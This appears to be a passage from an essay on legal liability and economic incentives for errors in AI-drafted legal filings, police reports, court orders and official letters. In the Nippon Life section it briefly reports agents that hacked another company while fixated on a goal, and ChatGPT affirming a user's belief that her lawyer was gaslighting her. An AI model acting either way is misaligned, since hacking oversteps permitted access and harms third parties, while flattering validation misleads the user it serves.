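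Federal oversight has also weakened. *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* (Goudsward and Heath, 2026) found from government records that nearly half of OPR's staff have left during President Trump's second term. The department has sued to stop a disciplinary case in Washington, D.C. against a former official, Jeffrey Clark. Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System* reports that attorneys general in 20 states warned the suit could put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local disciplinary authorities. The Clark case isn't about AI, but a ruling for the department could prevent local discipline after an OPR referral.

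### Who pays a government lawyer's penalty

A government lawyer who is fined individually must pay unless the employer covers it. Justice Department regulations allow the department to reimburse employees for money awards against them if the conduct was part of their job and paying serves the government's interest. The department can also contest the penalty. It appealed when a judge in an immigration case held one of its lawyers, Matthew Isihara, personally in contempt, even though Isihara had conceded that he "personally dropped the ball," according to Law & Crime.

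Courts can sometimes make the government itself pay the other side's legal fees. In *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), a case about Arkansas prison conditions, the Supreme Court upheld an order that the state's prison department pay $20,000 towards the prisoners' legal fees because officials had acted in bad faith. In civil cases, the Equal Access to Justice Act allows similar awards against the federal government.

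Recovering legal costs from the government is harder in criminal cases. In *United States v. Horn* (1994), a federal prosecutor secretly obtained copies of documents that defence lawyers had selected for their case. The trial judge ordered the government to pay the defence's resulting legal costs, but an appeals court cancelled the order because of sovereign immunity. Congress has since allowed some acquitted defendants to recover fees if the federal prosecution was "vexatious, frivolous, or in bad faith." One careless brief in an otherwise sound prosecution would hardly meet that test.

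Fines meant only to punish the government are even rarer. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), law professor Nicholas Parrillo studied contempt cases against federal agencies and found that higher courts almost always blocked the penalties.

California's appeals courts have more freedom, since their rules let them order payments to the court or to opposing lawyers. A $10,000 payment from Nevada County's prosecutors to the court would move money from the county's taxpayers to the state's, while a payment to the public defender would move it between two offices that the county funds. The district attorney would have less to spend, which might encourage more checking, but the public would pay either way. Dismissal or a disciplinary record therefore probably deters government lawyers more than a fine on their office does.

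### A football match that never took place

Police errors can do harm before a case reaches court. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence file mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

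The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI and blamed an ordinary internet search. In January 2026 he told the committee that the match had in fact come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A review by Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired two days later.

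The invented match may not have changed the outcome. The file had other faults, and Maccabi later announced that it would decline tickets even if the authorities lifted the ban. In English law a chief constable is liable for officers' wrongful acts, and the police budget pays any damages. But a supporter who lost only the chance to attend a match would struggle to find a claim worth bringing. Guildford suffered the clearest personal consequences, probably as much for the false account he gave Parliament as for the false match.

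### Disclosure laws for AI-written police reports

Police officers in the United States increasingly start their reports from AI drafts. In Heber City, Utah, one draft said an officer had turned into a frog, because the body camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Any reader would catch that error, but the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which refused to accept AI-drafted reports in 2024, described a more worrying one. An otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene.

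Two states passed laws on AI-drafted police reports in 2025. Utah requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. It also requires a disclosure in any report that contains AI-generated text, and the report's author must certify that they have read it and checked its accuracy.

California's law, Senate Bill 524, took effect in January 2026 and goes further. A police report drafted with AI must name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it processed.

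Keeping the first draft is probably the most useful of these requirements, because Axon's Draft One did not record which words the AI wrote, as EFF found. With the draft, a defence lawyer can see whether the officer changed anything and, if not, ask about it in court. The draft might also help show that the officer was reckless, which could defeat the officer's qualified immunity if the false statement had supported a warrant.

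But neither law compensates someone whom a report wrongly accuses. The signature makes the officer more clearly responsible and gives the software supplier a stronger argument that the reviewer was at fault. If every report from a department carries the same mandatory sentence about AI, judges and defence lawyers may stop noticing it. The laws also do little for a defendant who pleads guilty within days, before any lawyer has compared the draft with the video.

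### Judges who withdrew their orders

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-introduced errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion contained invented quotations and gave the opposite of some cases' actual outcomes. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that do not appear in the law.

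Neals withdrew the opinion. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one, called the errors clerical and declined to explain them further. Both judges gave explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals said an intern had broken his office's rules by using ChatGPT for research. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had issued it before the usual checks.

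Wingate had used almost the same word as Renfer, who lost his job partly for lack of candour. Opposing parties cannot ask for a judge to be fined. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint, which other judges decide, but only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

Judge Neals adopted a written AI policy, and Judge Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review each draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, that permits AI but warns judges against delegating decisions to it and tells users to verify its output. California required state courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies by mid-December 2025, and New York's court system limited its judges and staff to approved tools. These are mostly internal management rules, so a litigant harmed by a breach cannot claim money under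 them.

Judges also miss errors in orders that lawyers draft for them. American judges often ask the winning side to write the order, then sign it. In a Georgia divorce, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited two nonexistent cases. The state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, but the wife had to appeal to get that result. Santina and colleagues note that a California judge also signed a lawyer's draft order with AI-invented citations.

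A corrected order fixes the record quickly if someone notices the error. In the New Jersey case, CorMedix's own lawyer noticed it, so the company paid to have the court's opinion checked, and none of the new rules would reimburse it.

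## Can the developer be sued directly?

The penalties for lawyers, prosecutors and police officers do not apply to the company whose model wrote the false sentence. The buyer in the flood-letter example could sue that company, and the cap in the county's contract would not limit the claim. But the buyer would have to show that the company committed a legal wrong against someone it had no contract with.

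As of early December 2026, no reported ruling or settlement has required an AI developer to pay a lawyer, a public agency or someone who relied on an official document for a false statement in that document, although a confidential settlement could have gone unnoticed. The closest cases are lawsuits over chatbot answers about named people and companies, and one over court filings that a litigant drafted with ChatGPT.

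### Negligence and purely financial losses

To win a negligence claim, the buyer would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which usually bars negligence damages for purely financial harm between parties without a contract. If a careless driver knocks down a power line, the owner of a car beneath it can sue for the damage, but a shop that loses a day's sales because of the outage generally cannot.

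California's supreme court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas escaped from a storage site near Los Angeles for months, thousands of residents temporarily moved out, and local businesses lost customers. The court refused to let the businesses sue for lost income, partly because it saw no sensible way to decide which of the many people who lost money should recover it. A developer could make this argument more forcefully, because its model helps write documents for a huge number of readers the developer knows nothing about.

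The same court had made an exception in *J'Aire Corporation v. Gregory* (1979). A builder working for Sonoma County was late in renovating a restaurant at the county's airport. The restaurant's operator rented the space from the county and had no contract with the builder, but the court let the operator sue the builder for lost profits. It considered, among other things, how far the county's contract with the builder was meant to affect the operator and how foreseeable the harm was. The builder knew which business a delay would hurt, while the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable knowledge of an individual house buyer. A contractor that sold counties a service specifically for answering house buyers' questions about flood zones would be in a position much more like the builder's.

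The buyer would then have to prove carelessness. Even a carefully built model makes some errors, so one wrong flood zone proves little. The buyer would need evidence of a specific failing, such as a fault the developer knew about and did not fix. The developer would answer that it had told the county to check every fact and that the employee had not.

Blaming the employee might not save the developer much money. In California, each defendant who shares responsibility for a loss can owe all of the economic damages, so a developer that a jury found 10 percent at fault might have to pay the full $300,000. If the county had validly accepted OpenAI's standard indemnity for claims about output, the developer could then ask the county to reimburse it, and the county would end up paying for the buyer's loss despite its immunity.

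### Negligent misrepresentation

Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, allows some claims for purely financial loss. People who supply false information in the course of business to guide others in their business dealings can owe damages if they were careless in obtaining or communicating it and the claimant justifiably relied on it.

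The claimant must also belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or knew that its customer meant to guide. The loss must come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind. The buyer in *Glanzer v. Shepard* would meet this test because the public weighers knew that this particular buyer would pay according to their certificate.

California's supreme court adopted this approach for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors who lost money when Osborne Computer failed sued the auditor that had approved its accounts. The court held that an auditor may be liable to the limited group that section 552 describes, but does not owe a general duty of care to everyone who reads its report.

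The buyer of the flooded house would have trouble qualifying as a member of such a group. The county used the developer's model to write the buyer a letter, but the developer did not know about the letter and had sold the county a general-purpose writing tool. The developer had also told the county not to rely on unchecked facts, which makes it hard to argue that the developer supplied the flood zone for anyone's guidance.

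Even a company whose business is checking flood zones may not be liable to a homeowner for an error. In *Audler v. CBC Innovis* (2008), a company working for a mortgage lender had wrongly reported that a Louisiana house lay outside the high-risk flood zone. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the homeowner's lawsuit against the company.

Section 552 fits police reports even less well, because a person wrongly accused in a report has not relied on it in a business deal.

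### Whether a false sentence is a defective product

Under strict product liability, even a careful manufacturer can owe damages for an injury caused by its defective product. A claimant would therefore not have to prove what the developer did wrong during training, but would first have to show that the AI's output, or the software behind it, counts as a product.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to work as designed.

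In the flood-letter case, the buyer would compare the drafting service to a chart, and the developer would compare it to a book. The chart comparison fits a tool that looks up flood zones better than it fits a general chatbot.

A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She let product liability claims continue to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The buyer could likewise argue that the tool's design was defective because it let the tool name a flood zone without consulting a map.

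Product liability has its own economic loss rule, however, which generally limits recovery to injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. The buyer mainly lost money by overpaying for a house that would have flooded no matter who owned it. A court might treat ruined furniture as property damage, because the buyer would have kept it somewhere drier if the letter had been right, but that claim would be worth much less than $300,000.

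### Defamation in American courts

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation. It does not require physical harm, so the economic loss rule does not block these claims. Claimants have made more progress with defamation than with the other routes. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth.

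OpenAI won the first major US ruling on a chatbot's false statement, *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

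The court gave three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because he had seen repeated warnings about errors and the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. Walters had shown neither negligence nor the actual malice that a public figure must prove. He had also admitted that he suffered no actual damages.

The judge's reasoning on negligence would matter in any claim over an official document. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it had taken. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading."

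Commentators disagree about the effect of this reasoning. The think tank AEI published an argument that it encourages every AI company to try to reduce false output. Goldman, a law professor, points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judges it. He also thinks the case was too weak to settle much, and notes that if warnings alone defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind will fail.

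Warnings should matter less for official documents. Riehl read the false statement in a chat window full of warnings, whereas the buyer of the house read a signed letter from the county that had none. A prosecutor reading a police report wouldn't see a warning either. But the developer would argue that its warnings did reach the officer or employee who used the tool, and that the public body was responsible for what happened next. The law also often protects statements in police reports and court papers from defamation claims.

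Other lawsuits have got further. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on July 24 to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who alleges that Google's Bard chatbot produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", according to Claims Journal (2026). The decision only lets the case continue, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) notes that Delaware makes it unusually easy to get past this stage. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta, which settled in August 2025.

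The clearest financial loss is in a case brought by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that has claimed more than $24 million from Google. Late in 2024, the company noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had read in Google results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though the government had never sued it. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who believed the false statement and acted on it.

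Companies that run websites usually rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for what other people post. The Hoover discussion with law professor Eugene Volokh explains why this protection does not cover text that a company's own AI generates.

Defamation law would not help the buyer of the flooded house, because the letter's false statement was about land and damaged nobody's reputation. A related claim, injurious falsehood, covers false statements about property. It would suit an owner who lost a sale because a letter wrongly placed the house inside the flood zone, but the owner would have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The best defamation claim would belong to someone wrongly accused in an AI-drafted police report.

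### The Munich ruling against Google

A German court has gone further than any American one in treating AI output as the company's own statement. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher's online shop. Anyone who ran that search could see a summary saying that the business was known for dubious practices. The summary linked the publisher and a related company to businesses they had nothing to do with. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention either company.

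The regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on May 28 that the summary was Google's own content. It was written in the AI's own words and structure, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google chose to offer the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms. Google therefore could not use the legal protections that search engines and hosting companies have for other people's content.

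Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the chance to disprove a statement with further research does not usually excuse whoever made it. The summary read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them. The same could be said of a drafting tool if users had to check every sentence.

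The Munich ruling left two questions open. The Georgia court relied on repeated warnings, but the Munich judges found none in the summary itself, so they did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have protected Google. They also considered whether a company might have to check its AI's statements only after a complaint. They did not need to settle this because the publishers had complained to Google in early February, and a search eight days later still produced a very similar summary.

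The publishers won no damages, only an interim injunction, which they could obtain without proving that Google was at fault. Google must stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it must pay 80 percent of the court costs. Google said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). German law is also unsettled. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Berlin court ruled on AI search only days later, and the law firm SKW Schwarz describes German courts taking different approaches.

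The Munich court's reasoning does not apply easily to the flood letter. Google showed its summary to the public under its own name. A drafting service gives its text to an employee, who sends it out in the county's name, so under that reasoning the statement is probably the county's. A public body's chatbot is closer to Google's case, but the public still sees the agency's website and may never learn which developer's model it uses.

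### Practising law without a licence

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case in federal court in Chicago, has come closer than any other lawsuit to making a developer pay for the harm caused by AI-drafted court documents. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life Insurance Company of America over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her it was impossible.

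According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in March, she put his reply into ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge refused. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests that the judge accept certain facts as established. One filing cited a 2013 ruling, *Carr v. Gateway*, but the page reference led to an unrelated case about overtime pay. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, they received a summary with the same false reference.

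Nippon seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract. Nippon must prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it.
- OpenAI helped her abuse the legal process, which means using court procedures for an improper purpose. Nippon argues that her purpose was revenge.
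- OpenAI practised law without a licence. Illinois courts define legal practice broadly enough to include drafting court papers and giving legal advice outside court.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It wrote that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal expertise, according to RTÉ. It also argued that software that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

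Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. It claimed that OpenAI showed its intent through how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. It also cited OpenAI's report on agents that hacked another company, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT for widening access to justice while denying that it gives legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, because a tool can be useful without intending anything. Nippon's argument about monitoring is also risky because, if it succeeded, courts might treat a developer as knowing about every contract that any user typed into a chat.

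The licensing claim avoids some of this difficulty, but Nippon based it on an awkward law, a statute about unlicensed persons. The obvious fit, according to Kalish, is a newer Illinois statute, from 1917, that forbids corporations to provide legal services. The case was still pending on October 9, and no ruling has appeared in the news since.

Nippon's main loss is the money it spent answering meritless filings, most of which would have been meritless even with real citations. A win for Nippon could still matter to public bodies, which also have to answer filings from people without lawyers. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 percent of such filings. If Nippon wins, a county that spent $20,000 answering filings that cite invented cases could try to recover its costs from the developer when the person who filed them has no money.

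The licensing route would not help the buyer of the flooded house, because stating a flood zone is not legal advice. It would also be a poor fit for Kyle Kjoller, the jailed man in Nevada County, because a licensed prosecutor signed and filed the brief that cited invented cases. A New York bill would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, but such a law would probably not have helped Nippon, which was the user's opponent.

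### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar defence when it told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The law does not create a duty of care or a new right to sue, and it preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer of the county's drafting tool could no longer argue that the model had acted on its own, but it could still make its stronger arguments, that it owed the buyer no duty of care and that the employee should have checked the map. The ban on blaming the model also applies to the county as a user of AI, although the county would rely on its immunity.

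### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether software is one. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

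The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so an EU citizen who overpaid for a house because of an AI-drafted letter could not use it to recover the overpayment. A patient who fell ill because an AI tool wrote the wrong dose into a hospital discharge letter would have a much stronger claim, and might be able to sue both the company that sold the tool and the developer of the model inside it.

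Even the patient may face an argument about whether information is a product. The directive's introduction treats software as a product, but not the content of digital files such as e-books. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The EU's top court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that its model's text is like the column, while the patient would argue that the software itself malfunctioned.

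A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission put forward in 2022, might have done more for people with financial losses. It would have made fault easier to prove in ordinary national lawsuits, for example by letting courts presume that a company's breach of certain duties had caused the AI's harmful output. In countries that already compensate financial loss, the directive could have removed one of the hardest steps in the claim, though it would not have created a new duty to strangers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

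### Bills in the US Congress

Two bills that senators introduced in 2025 would shift the cost of AI errors in opposite directions, though neither has become law. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. As introduced, it defined harm broadly enough to include financial injury, so the economic loss rule might not bar the buyer's claim. The buyer would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect, not the employee's failure to check, caused the loss.

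Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many civil claims when a licensed professional, such as a lawyer or doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and the protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. The bill would probably not apply to the flood letter, because the county employee who wrote it is not a licensed professional. It could apply when a lawyer cites invented cases in a filing, and a client who lost because of them could then sue only the lawyer.

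## Would developers make fewer errors if they paid for them?

The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue developers. Whether a law like this would reduce errors depends on who can prevent them cheaply and how much buyers know about the tools they use. Economists have studied this kind of question since 1960, mostly with examples about cattle, cars and restaurants.

### Bargaining instead of liability

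In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, adding it costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, so he gives up $3 by adding it. Either way, he adds the steer only if it brings in more than $3. Liability affects how much money each of them ends up with, but not the size of the herd.

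By the same reasoning, a developer that owed nothing for errors would still make every worthwhile improvement, because the people who stood to lose would pay for it. Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, which can easily cost more than they gain. The buyer of the flooded house would have had to strike a deal with the developer before the letter existed. Medema (2020), who traces the history of Coase's idea, adds that even if bargaining is free, the outcome is the same under either rule only if, among other things, wealth doesn't limit what people can offer, and a family that needs a benefit to pay the rent has little to offer a software company.

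The county is in a better position because it already has a contract with the developer. It could bargain for more reliable software on behalf of everyone who reads its letters, if it had a reason to.

### The least-cost avoider

Where bargaining fails, the legal rule matters. Guido Calabresi, a law professor, argued in the 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* that the law should put the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits the book with giving the field its language, including the phrase "cheapest cost avoider." Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a test for courts. Under this test, a judge decides which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result, without having to work out the best precaution.

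The employee is probably best placed to catch a wrong flood zone, because they can check the map in a minute. The developer or contractor may be best placed to prevent a fabricated citation, because it can connect its tool to a legal database once for every lawyer who uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests also asking who can afford to remedy the harm, which is a reason against relying on a lawyer who works alone.

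### A model with two kinds of care

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, describes a standard model in which both sides of an accident can take care. It adapts easily to official documents. The developer spends *x* on making the tool reliable, and the signer spends *y* on checking. (The county and its employee count as one party here.) An error occurs with probability *p*(*x*, *y*), which falls as either of them spends more, and it causes a loss *L*. The total cost to everyone is

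*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

This total is lowest when each party spends up to the point where its last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If *L* is $20,000, another dollar is worth spending if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 1 in 20,000.

The developer cares about its own costs, not the total. If it bears a share *s* of the loss, it chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *s* × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

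A developer that bears a share *s* of the loss from an error stops spending on prevention when another dollar would prevent less than 1/*s* dollars of loss. If it bears half the loss, it ignores any precaution that prevents less than $2 of loss per dollar spent. At a 1 percent share, the threshold is $100. If it bears none of the loss, liability gives it no reason to spend anything, however large the loss is. Developers' standard contracts and the difficulty of suing developers keep *s* close to zero.

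Developers who don't pay for errors still spend money on accuracy because customers want accurate tools. Whether that is enough depends on how well customers can judge each tool's accuracy. Shavell (1980) illustrates this in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* with restaurants that owe nothing for food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones, and a restaurant has to be clean to compete. If diners know only the average risk, they can't tell when a restaurant has paid for a cleaner kitchen, so it can't charge more and kitchens stay dirty.

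*AI as a Credence Good*, by Zhang, Li and Bao, points out that buyers often can't fully observe an AI tool's reliability, or what its errors cost, even after using it. A county buying a drafting tool is probably in this position, because a wrong letter can look just like a right one and the person it harms may never tell the county.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models these ideas with a developer and an expert who uses its tool. When only the expert is liable and can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, the developer invests nothing. When the expert can see the tool's accuracy, the developer invests the right amount under the same rule, because it can charge for accuracy. If neither is liable, the expert checks too little and the developer invests nothing. An immune county with a disclaimer in its contract is close to this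 case.

### A $50,000 improvement

Suppose a county issues 10,000 documents a year with an AI tool, and 10 of them contain consequential errors that cost $20,000 each, for a total loss of $200,000 a year. The developer could halve the errors for $50,000 a year. That would prevent $100,000 of losses, so the improvement is worth making.

Because the county is immune, the people who relied on the documents bear most of the loss. Each error costs the county only about $1,000, mostly in staff time, so it won't pay $50,000 for an improvement that would save it $5,000 a year. The developer won't pay either, because it owes nothing for the errors. The other $95,000 of savings would go to people who don't yet know they will receive a wrong letter.

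If the county had to compensate those people in full and could see the tool's error rate, the improvement would save it $100,000. The county could pay the developer $75,000 to make the improvement, and both would be $25,000 better off. The contract would not have to make the developer liable. Coase's reasoning works here because only two parties need to agree and they already deal with each other.

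The deal would also fail if the county couldn't see the error rate, because the developer could take the $75,000 and change nothing. A sensible county would expect this and refuse to pay.

### Spreading the cost over many customers

The $50,000 is easier to justify if it buys something every customer can use. A developer pays only once to train its model to flag flood zones it can't determine. If 100 identical counties use the tool, the training costs $500 per county, and even an immune county would pay that to save $5,000. The training breaks even at ten counties.

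Other improvements cost just as much per county no matter how many customers the developer has. The developer might have to connect the tool to each county's own maps, or have the model check every letter a second time, which at $5 a letter comes to $50,000 for 10,000 letters.

The table shows whether the developer would make each kind of improvement under different rules, assuming the developer acts only for money and the county checks its letters as carefully as before.

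| Rule | $50,000 for each county | $50,000 once, for 100 counties |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules: disclaimer, immunity and hidden error rates | No | No |
| Developer reimburses the county's own $1,000 per error | No | Yes |
| County can see error rates | No | Yes |
| County compensates victims in full | No | No |
| County compensates victims and can see error rates | Yes | Yes |
| County compensates victims and the developer reimburses it | Yes | Yes |
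| Developer compensates victims directly | Yes | Yes |

Disclaimers, immunity and hidden error rates do more damage together than any of them would alone. If the developer dropped its disclaimer and liability cap and promised to cover all the county's losses, the promise would be worth only $10,000 a year, because a county that owes its victims nothing has almost no loss to pass back. Ending immunity alone would make the county check its letters more carefully, but it would not improve the software, since the county still couldn't tell which software was better or recover anything from the developer.

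The main obstacle to improvements that serve many customers is that buyers can't see a tool's error rate. Federal agencies that test the tools they buy, as the GSA's new clause allows, may therefore get much of the benefit of liability without a lawsuit. But a buyer that bears only a twentieth of the loss will pay only for improvements that prevent at least $20 of loss per dollar, and many worthwhile improvements prevent less.

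### The case for leaving the loss with signers

The signer often knows things that the developer cannot. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the least-cost-avoider test to securities law and concludes that a brokerage that uses a general AI model and has its own compliance team is much more likely than the developer to be good at preventing violations. This argument also fits a law firm, but less so a small county office, where nobody has the job of checking.

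Another argument is that developer liability would weaken checking. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the expert decides whether to act on a risky recommendation from the tool and can pay to check it first. In the paper's main numerical illustration, which uses invented figures, a liable expert ignores the tool if it is less than about 14 percent reliable, checks it if it is between 14 and 89 percent reliable, and trusts it unchecked above that. If the developer is liable instead, the same expert acts on every favourable recommendation without checking. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, also found that strict liability for the manufacturer can stop the human user from exercising judgment.

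How much developer liability would weaken the checking of official documents depends on who bears the loss now. In these models, experts start out paying for the harm, so shifting the loss to the developer removes their reason to check. A county with immunity already pays only $1,000 of each $20,000 loss. If the developer paid the victim's $19,000 and the county still lost its $1,000, the county employee would have no less reason to check than before.

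The danger is more serious for a private law firm that pays malpractice claims, though court sanctions and professional discipline would still fall on the signer. De Chiara and colleagues found that when experts have a lot of their own reputation at stake, developer liability can even lead to more checking than expert liability. Experts who can pass on part of the risk use tools they would otherwise have refused to rely on, and they check the output.

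A more accurate tool can weaken the incentive to check its drafts, whoever is liable. Suppose the county's tool makes 40 consequential errors a year, and staff catch 30 of them by checking every letter at $2 each. The checks cost $20,000 and save the immune county $30,000. If the developer then halves the tool's errors to 20, the same checks catch 15 and save only $15,000. A county that counts only its own costs would stop checking, and 20 wrong letters would go out instead of 10. A county that bore the full loss would keep checking, because the 15 errors its staff caught would have cost it $300,000.

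Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the people and courts involved spend a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. In the county's case, five errors would remain after the $50,000 improvement. Compensating the victims would take $100,000, and the legal work might cost another $100,000, which cancels out the losses that the improvement prevented. At that rate, liability would have to prevent more than half of all errors to pay for itself. It would also compensate victims, but Shavell points out that insurance can do this much more cheaply, so liability has to be justified largely by the accidents it prevents.

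A fixed payment for a proven error, without a trial, would lower legal costs but give some victims too much and others too little.

Finally, the developer would raise its price. If it had to pay $19,000 for each of the five remaining errors as well as $50,000 for the improvement, it would need another $145,000 a year from the county. Shavell's 1980 article treats a price that includes the cost of harm as an advantage, because buyers then use a risky product only where it is worth the risk. But a county would still be immune for letters that its own employees wrote, so it could avoid the higher price by going back to employees, who made more mistakes than the tool.

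Geistfeld (2026) makes a related objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, arguing that strict liability for AI companies could sharply raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is meant to protect.

### The case for sharing it

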